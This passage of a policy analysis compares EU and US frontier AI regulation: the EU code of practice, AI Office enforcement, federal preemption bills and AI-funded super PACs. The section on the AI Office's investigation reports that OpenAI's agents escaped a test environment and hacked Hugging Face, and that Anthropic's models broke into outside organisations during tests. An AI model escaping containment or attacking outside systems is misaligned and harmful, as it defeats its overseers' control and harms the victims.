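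The most disputed measure was external evaluation. The March 2025 draft required developers to have independent outsiders assess a model's systemic risks before release, including by testing it. Companies objected, with some reason, that this went beyond the Act, which lets developers do their own evaluations. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code keeps the requirement but narrows it to evaluations of the model. It also exempts developers if their model is comparable to one already considered safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

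Both exceptions could come to cover more cases, because a developer that releases a slightly better model every two months can often argue that the new one resembles the last, and because there are few qualified evaluators. Even so, evaluators under the code test what the model can do, which Illinois does not require. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises.

The list of risks also became shorter. The first draft named six, among them large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By March 2025 the draft required developers to assess only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft made assessing other risks voluntary when the law did not. The final code keeps the four but also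 requires developers to look systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The final code has stronger incident-reporting requirements than the American laws. CSIS lists the code's deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach under the code, so a developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. Legislators in California and New York removed that duty from their bills.

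The final code is weaker than the November draft on both external evaluation and risks, and developers' lobbying probably explains much of the difference. But it goes further than the Act by requiring developers to bring in outside evaluators. California's audit requirement disappeared in private talks, whereas independent chairs drafted the EU code, so companies seeking changes had to persuade Bengio and his colleagues rather than a governor's office.

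### Who signed

The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. A developer that refuses to sign has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more detailed requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that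 the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Musk's partial signature suggests that the safety chapter was not the most burdensome part of the code for developers. Leading developers already had safety frameworks, and Oxford researchers cited by CSIS found that several companies' frameworks had much in common with the code. Copyright rules threaten something more valuable, the supply of training data, and have organised support from publishers, record companies and film studios. In Wilson's terms, this is interest-group politics, because there are lobbies on both sides.

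### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The amending regulation for AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk uses.

| Part of the Act | Who bears the cost | Start date before | Start date now |
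|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Companies and public bodies across the economy | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Manufacturers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | Model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

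The Omnibus did not relax frontier developers' duties to evaluate their models, reduce risks or report incidents. The law firm DLA Piper points out that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place.

It did give the AI Office more authority over the same companies. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI products that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the Office's new powers, which include on-site inspections, binding commitments and periodic penalty payments. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office will also receive the serious incident reports for these products. Developers benefit too, since they will deal with one supervisor in Brussels instead of up to 27 national ones.

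### Why the duty with many payers moved

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the manufacturers Airbus and Mercedes-Benz and the model developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause of both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but four months later it proposed to delay the high-risk rules alone. By Olson's logic, the five or six developers should have won a postponement more easily than the thousands of hospitals, banks and manufacturers covered by the high-risk rules.

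The official explanation is that the high-risk rules were not ready. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished. Christoph notes that the original proposal tied the length of the delay to when those standards became available. Developers of general-purpose models already had their code of practice. The high-risk rules also needed enforcers in every member state, whereas the AI Office could supervise models without them. As late as August 2026, the European Commission reminded governments in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) to designate national authorities and give them enough resources.

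This explanation is good but probably incomplete. Legislators ended up with fixed dates, so companies keep the whole delay even if the standards are finished early. Fixed dates make planning easier, which may be the only reason for them. A further postponement after the standards are finished would be much harder to explain by a lack of readiness.

Part of the explanation is who has to pay for compliance. European manufacturers and banks had already solved Olson's organising problem, since they belong to trade associations that they joined for other reasons. Opposing one more rule takes such an association little extra effort. Its members also employ millions of voters across the member states and enjoy more public sympathy than Silicon Valley does, and both factors are on Callander's list. Frontier developers, apart from Mistral, have few allies in European parliaments. Colorado, which had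 passed the closest American equivalent of the high-risk rules, also postponed and rewrote its law.

Timing also helped the frontier duties. They had already applied for three months when the Commission made its proposal, and most of the companies had signed the code. Removing duties that companies were already meeting would have looked more like a retreat than delaying duties that had not started. The developers also had less reason to fight, because the code mostly described what they were already doing. Counting the companies that pay for compliance doesn't show how much each has to change, and a bank that has never documented its credit-scoring software faces a bigger change from the Act than Anthropic does.

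### The AI Office's powers and staff

Christoph describes three stages the AI Office can go through with a model developer. It can first demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code. It can then order the developer to comply, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. Before an evaluation or an order, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

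The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, which is close to the revenue threshold in the American state laws. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Even if that developer saw only a one-in-twenty chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected loss would be €30 million, enough to pay for a serious compliance department. In California, New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, whatever the company's size.

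A regulation on procedure followed on 10 August 2026. It covers how developers must provide access to a model, how the Commission selects experts, and what rights a company has before it is fined. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

Staffing is the weak point. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A later AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, put the total at around 125. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

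These numbers are small compared with the legal departments of the companies involved, but the AI Office is still much larger than DIGIT, its counterpart in New York. The Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the Office to systemic risks and help it evaluate models. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report.

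### From requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and recalls the Office as very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

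So within weeks of gaining the power to ask, the Office was asking about external evaluation, the measure in the code that companies had fought hardest. The second set shows the influence of copyright holders, who want those summaries to find out whether developers used their work. Nobody has a comparable financial interest in the answers about safety, but the Office also asked for those.

By then the summer's incidents had changed the agenda. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 11 September a Commission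 spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" that developers got their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also mentioned recalling models, the harshest measure in the Act, and that the Commission had not previously raised recalls in connection with particular incidents.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected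 the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the replies to 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined any model developer by then.

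Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is timid. It began enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms in August 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, Christoph notes, and the Commission did not fine X until December 2025.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and these models were being tested. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complained to AFP of "legislative gaps" that leave Europeans unprotected during this phase.

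The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading would cover the most important cases, but it fits the text poorly because a model that escapes from a laboratory has not been put on sale. The official cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. Since the victim was American, the Commission would have to show some effect in Europe, which is probably why it asked about European organisations.

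The Commission could make a more cautious argument, based on the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then accuse the company of careless testing and would not need to prove that the escaped model was on the market. The companies could reply that the research exemption covers this duty too. If EU courts agreed, a developer could run dangerous models internally for months before its duties began. That would weaken the Act more than any concession the industry won while the code was being drafted.

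### American pressure

The United States has opposed these rules since President Trump returned to office. In April 2025 its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

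None of this has visibly changed the duties. The code, published three months after the American letter, still included external evaluation, and the Omnibus did not change the frontier duties. The AI Office gained its powers on the planned date, days after Trump's threat, and used them on American companies within weeks. Washington would presumably have preferred the EU to postpone the part of the Act that falls mainly on American firms.

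The pressure may have more effect on penalties. An EU official told AFP anonymously that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. This is only one official's view, but it is plausible, and outsiders would not notice a fine that the Commission decided not to impose. Settling through binding commitments could let the Commission claim a result without a confrontation. The Commission also withdrew a separate proposal to make it easier to sue AI companies for harm. It did so in February 2025, the week that Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but said the reason was that member states and the Parliament were not going to agree.

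The US government can also limit what the AI Office learns. In June 2026 it barred non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. As a result, the Office had to wait months to test Mythos, according to AFP, and an official conceded that this could happen again. The Act gives the Commission a right to examine a model, but an American company cannot give it access if the US government forbids the export.

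Organised groups are pushing the Commission in the other direction. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations urged it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those organisations, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Meanwhile, the Commission hoped that Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make Washington easier to deal with, and resumed its campaign for a global agreement on AI.

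## Congress and the White House: attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration objects to American states' AI laws as well as to Europe's. Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws by passing a statute. The administration, Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry have sought such a statute for AI since May 2025, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it. The president then tried to do something similar by executive order. The leading bill in the House now has a Democratic co-author who wants to let stricter state laws stand.

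### Why companies prefer one legislature to fifty

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that opposed SB 53 and the Illinois audit, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. It fights such bills one at a time and often loses. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a committee hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but he signed it.

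For a frontier developer, losing once can be enough. It usually releases the same model everywhere, so one large state's rule can change what it does nationwide. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten states each have a 20 per cent chance of passing a costly duty, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them passes it is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

If lobbyists halve the odds in every state, the chance is still 65 per cent. A federal law overriding all ten would remove the risk and require only one campaign, and every developer would benefit whether or not it had paid for the lobbying. Olson expected rival firms to be allies in pursuing this sort of goal.

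How much the companies gain from overriding state laws depends on what Congress puts in place of requirements such as New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident.

- Under a ban, or moratorium, states may not regulate and no federal rule replaces theirs. Developers would have no deadline at all.
- Under a ceiling, no state may go beyond the federal rule. If Congress chose 15 days, developers would have 15 days in New York too.
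- Under a floor, the federal rule overrides only weaker state laws. New York could keep its 72 hours, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to give way.

A floor is worth least to the companies, because they would still have to satisfy the strictest state.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to deploy. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares this wording with later proposals. Large technology companies and investors wanted the moratorium, but Anthropic did not, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued publicly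 that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this fast.

The sponsors put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The bill's many tax and spending provisions also drew attention away from the clause on AI. The House passed the bill by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the moratorium.

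Reconciliation bills may not contain provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. A state would have had to suspend its AI laws to receive a share of new funds.

By then, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had objected to the clause, which would have taken away powers they already held. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians and record companies wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people against AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Cruz negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws on children and voices. She abandoned the deal when these groups told her the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July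 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote margin overstates the opposition. Once Blackburn had withdrawn from the compromise, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The failure of the compromise is better evidence of how strong the opposition was. In Wilson's terms, a ban covering only frontier safety laws would have taken a diffuse benefit from an unorganised public, and in mid-2025 no state had enacted such a law. The sponsors instead wrote a much broader ban, which would have taken specific legal protections from groups that already had offices, lobbyists and friendly senators. This made the dispute a contest between organised interests, which Wilson calls interest-group politics, and the technology industry lost.

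A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 Blackburn proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combines preemption with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, interprets this as an attempt to overcome the earlier resistance. The groups Blackburn listed closely match those that had defeated the moratorium.

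### What the White House can do without Congress

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A draft had called state AI laws a "cumbersome" patchwork and criticized Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The order started several efforts against such laws. The table draws mainly on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

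| Measure | What it does | Legal force against a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Tells federal agencies to oppose state AI laws | None directly, since it binds only federal agencies |
| AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department | Sues states over their AI laws | None unless a court agrees |
| Funding condition | Denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | None, but a state pays for keeping its law |
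| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Recommends a national standard to Congress | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, proposed July 2026 | Argues that federal law already overrides some state AI laws | None as a proposal; a final version would only state the agency's view |

None of these can override a state law, because the Constitution gives that power to federal statutes and the regulations agencies make under them. The task force can argue that a state is interfering with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's restrictions on pork from other states.

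The funding condition applies only to the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband programme once a state has paid for its networks. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over it, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had also pushed back against the administration. They have a reasonable case, since Congress created the programme and normally sets the conditions on federal grants.

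The FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on their proposed statement. The statement relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a state law gives way when it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never mentioned preemption. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's original AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's argument is also hard to apply to AI safety laws because there is no federal AI safety scheme for them to conflict with.

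The March framework called for Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". It said states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could have kept generally applicable laws, including those protecting children. The framework also opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, favoring existing agencies and industry-led standards. Together, these proposals would have come close to banning frontier safety rules.

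A White House letter may have had more effect than any of these measures. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, wrote HB 286, a frontier safety bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and it passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia went on to defeat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, with almost 70 per cent of the vote. That result suggests that Republican state legislators can ignore the president on AI without necessarily losing their seats, though they still have reason to listen to him.

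### Colorado's law on uses of AI

Colorado's 2024 AI Act resembled the EU's rules for high-risk uses. It required companies to guard against discrimination and assess the system's effects if they used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan, a home or insurance. It also placed duties on the developers of such systems. The cost would have fallen on employers, banks, landlords and hospitals across the state as well as on technology companies.

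Colorado legislators postponed the state's AI act in August 2025. xAI and the Justice Department later sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits probably hastened the rewrite, but they cannot fully explain it. The legislature had postponed the act four months before Order 14365, local businesses had been lobbying against it since 2024, and Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it. Because Colorado changed the law before the courts decided the lawsuits, other states still do not know whether their laws would survive a similar suit.

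SB 53 had also annoyed the administration, but it took effect on time and California has kept it. As in the EU, the rules that burdened thousands of organisations gave way while those for a few frontier developers survived, probably for the same reasons. Because all of those reasons apply in both places, the two cases can't show which mattered most.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months after its defeat looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in both parties. This account comes from Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*.

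The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, was published for comment on 4 June without being introduced in Congress. It offered federal safety duties in return for a three-year override of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

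Some of those duties went beyond the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a federally licensed auditor to check every six months whether they were complying and whether their safeguards were adequate, while the Illinois audit covers only compliance. Developers would also have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. But the draft used California's 15-day reporting deadline rather than New York's 72-hour one, and it did not require developers to report incidents in which a model deceived them.

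Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also opposed it, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The trade groups BSA and ITI supported the draft, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not even serve as a basis for discussion.

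Much of this opposition concerned the word "development". A chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains a model could count as regulating development, even if legislators wrote it to protect children. Bullock, who studies AI law, thought courts would probably apply the override to more than the three frontier laws. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, and suggested "one-to-one" preemption instead, in which Congress would override state rules only on subjects where it had made its own rules.

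Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan did roughly that. They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that accumulate with a company's size:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
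- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual audit of its compliance.
- With more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, it would also have to hire a licensed verifier, with access to its records at any time, to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

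The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could hardly make that comparison precisely. The summary also includes no penalty for missing the standard, a gap Bullock had already noticed in the June draft. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

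The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million per day for each violation. California and New York had dropped their bans on releasing dangerous models, so a similar power is surprising in a bill with Republican sponsors. In return, the government would have to justify each order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. In June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model, without any such procedure. A developer that expects the government to intervene anyway might well prefer the FRONTIER Act.

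The July bill's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but could last longer. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, and the bill's summary mentions no expiry date. The clause appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new", because the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute it targets. State rules for companies that use AI and state laws protecting children would survive. Most of the groups that brought down the moratorium would therefore lose little from this bill, and its remaining opponents would mainly be state officials and AI safety advocates.

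In July, the House Science Committee approved eleven other bills, which contained most of the rest of the June draft. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### The case for one national standard

Preemption has arguments in its favor beyond the industry's interest in it. A catastrophe caused by a model built in California could kill people in Ohio, whose voters have no say in California's law. The federal government also has intelligence agencies, weapons experts and far more staff than any state. Bullock argues that officials need years to learn how to regulate something this technical, so Congress should start building that capacity now.

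Bullock applies this to Illinois's audit requirement, because the state law gives no agency explicit power to define auditor competence. A federal agency could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences. He also cites xAI, whose published safety framework complies with California's law but is cursory and general. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents.

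The industry mostly argues that inconsistent state laws are expensive to comply with. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do so. He told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules cost small firms most and that some may withdraw from difficult states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is sound for AI services in general but much weaker for frontier safety, where small firms are exempt and the three states copied most of their text from one another.

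CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 93.5 per cent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from companies adopting AI faster.

Federal revenue is usually about 17 per cent of GDP, so $561 billion in extra tax would require roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade, or a little under 1 per cent of GDP a year. For that to be true, state laws would have to slow AI adoption considerably, and adoption would have to raise productivity quickly. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA assumed both. The figure also covers all state AI laws. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system has no duties under SB 53, so very little of the $600 billion could come from overriding that law. The estimated saving to the Treasury also leaves out any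 harm the state laws would have prevented.

The best argument against a ceiling is Callander's point that nobody knows the right rule yet. While states set different reporting deadlines, regulators can compare what they learn. A federal ceiling would end that experiment, and Congress might take years to correct a mistake. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the same panel. A ceiling also makes oversight depend on one department, Commerce, and Bullock concedes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by letting state attorneys general enforce its transparency and audit duties, though not its emergency orders.

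Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest protections in any state. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way. Companies would get nearly uniform rules, because few states would have anything to add, but those rules would be the strictest in the country. Schruers told the panel that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not really preemption "for its own sake". If so, his members should find Butler's plan at least tolerable, and if they reject it, they probably care more about weaker rules than uniform ones.

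### Floors and the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws more protective than the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The election is the most likely reason for the revision, since from January Trahan will not need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House.

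On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy stressed that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The White House had opposed her state's bill nine months earlier.

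| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Introduced, in committee | Ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's revision (November) | Summary only | Floor |
| SAFE AI Act of Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer (November) | Outline only | Floor |

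Under a federal floor, someone must decide which law is more protective, and the answer may not be obvious. New York's law has a short reporting deadline, but it requires developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any theft of weights. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might uphold either one. If it compared them clause by clause, it could keep the stricter part of each, which would be good for safety but would leave developers with two sets of rules.

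Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a planned bill by Representative Ted Lieu to require shutdown capabilities. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January and wants federal safety standards that independent bodies verify.

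All of these bills still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. A federal floor also gives companies little reason to help, because they would take on federal duties and keep the state ones. More than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but some incoming committee chairs are resisting a proposed select panel on AI that would take over part of their work. Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one by then. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in the Utah legislature in the coming session.

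## The 2026 midterm elections: AI money on both sides

The midterms of 3 November 2026 decided who would vote on these bills, and people in the AI industry funded campaigns on both sides. Leading the Future, which gets most of its money from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants one national framework that overrides state AI laws. Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws without strong federal safeguards. Both work through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

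Olson's theory easily explains Leading the Future, because a few rich investors and executives pooled their money against rules that could cost all of them. It explains Public First less easily, which spent about as much to promote obligations that would mostly benefit strangers.

### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025, and Public First followed some months later to oppose it. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced their money through filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance. Each network has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

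| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei, employees of AI companies |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

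The two are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. A CNBC report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office found that both support some safeguards and agree on subjects such as protecting children online. They disagree mainly over whether states may keep their own laws.

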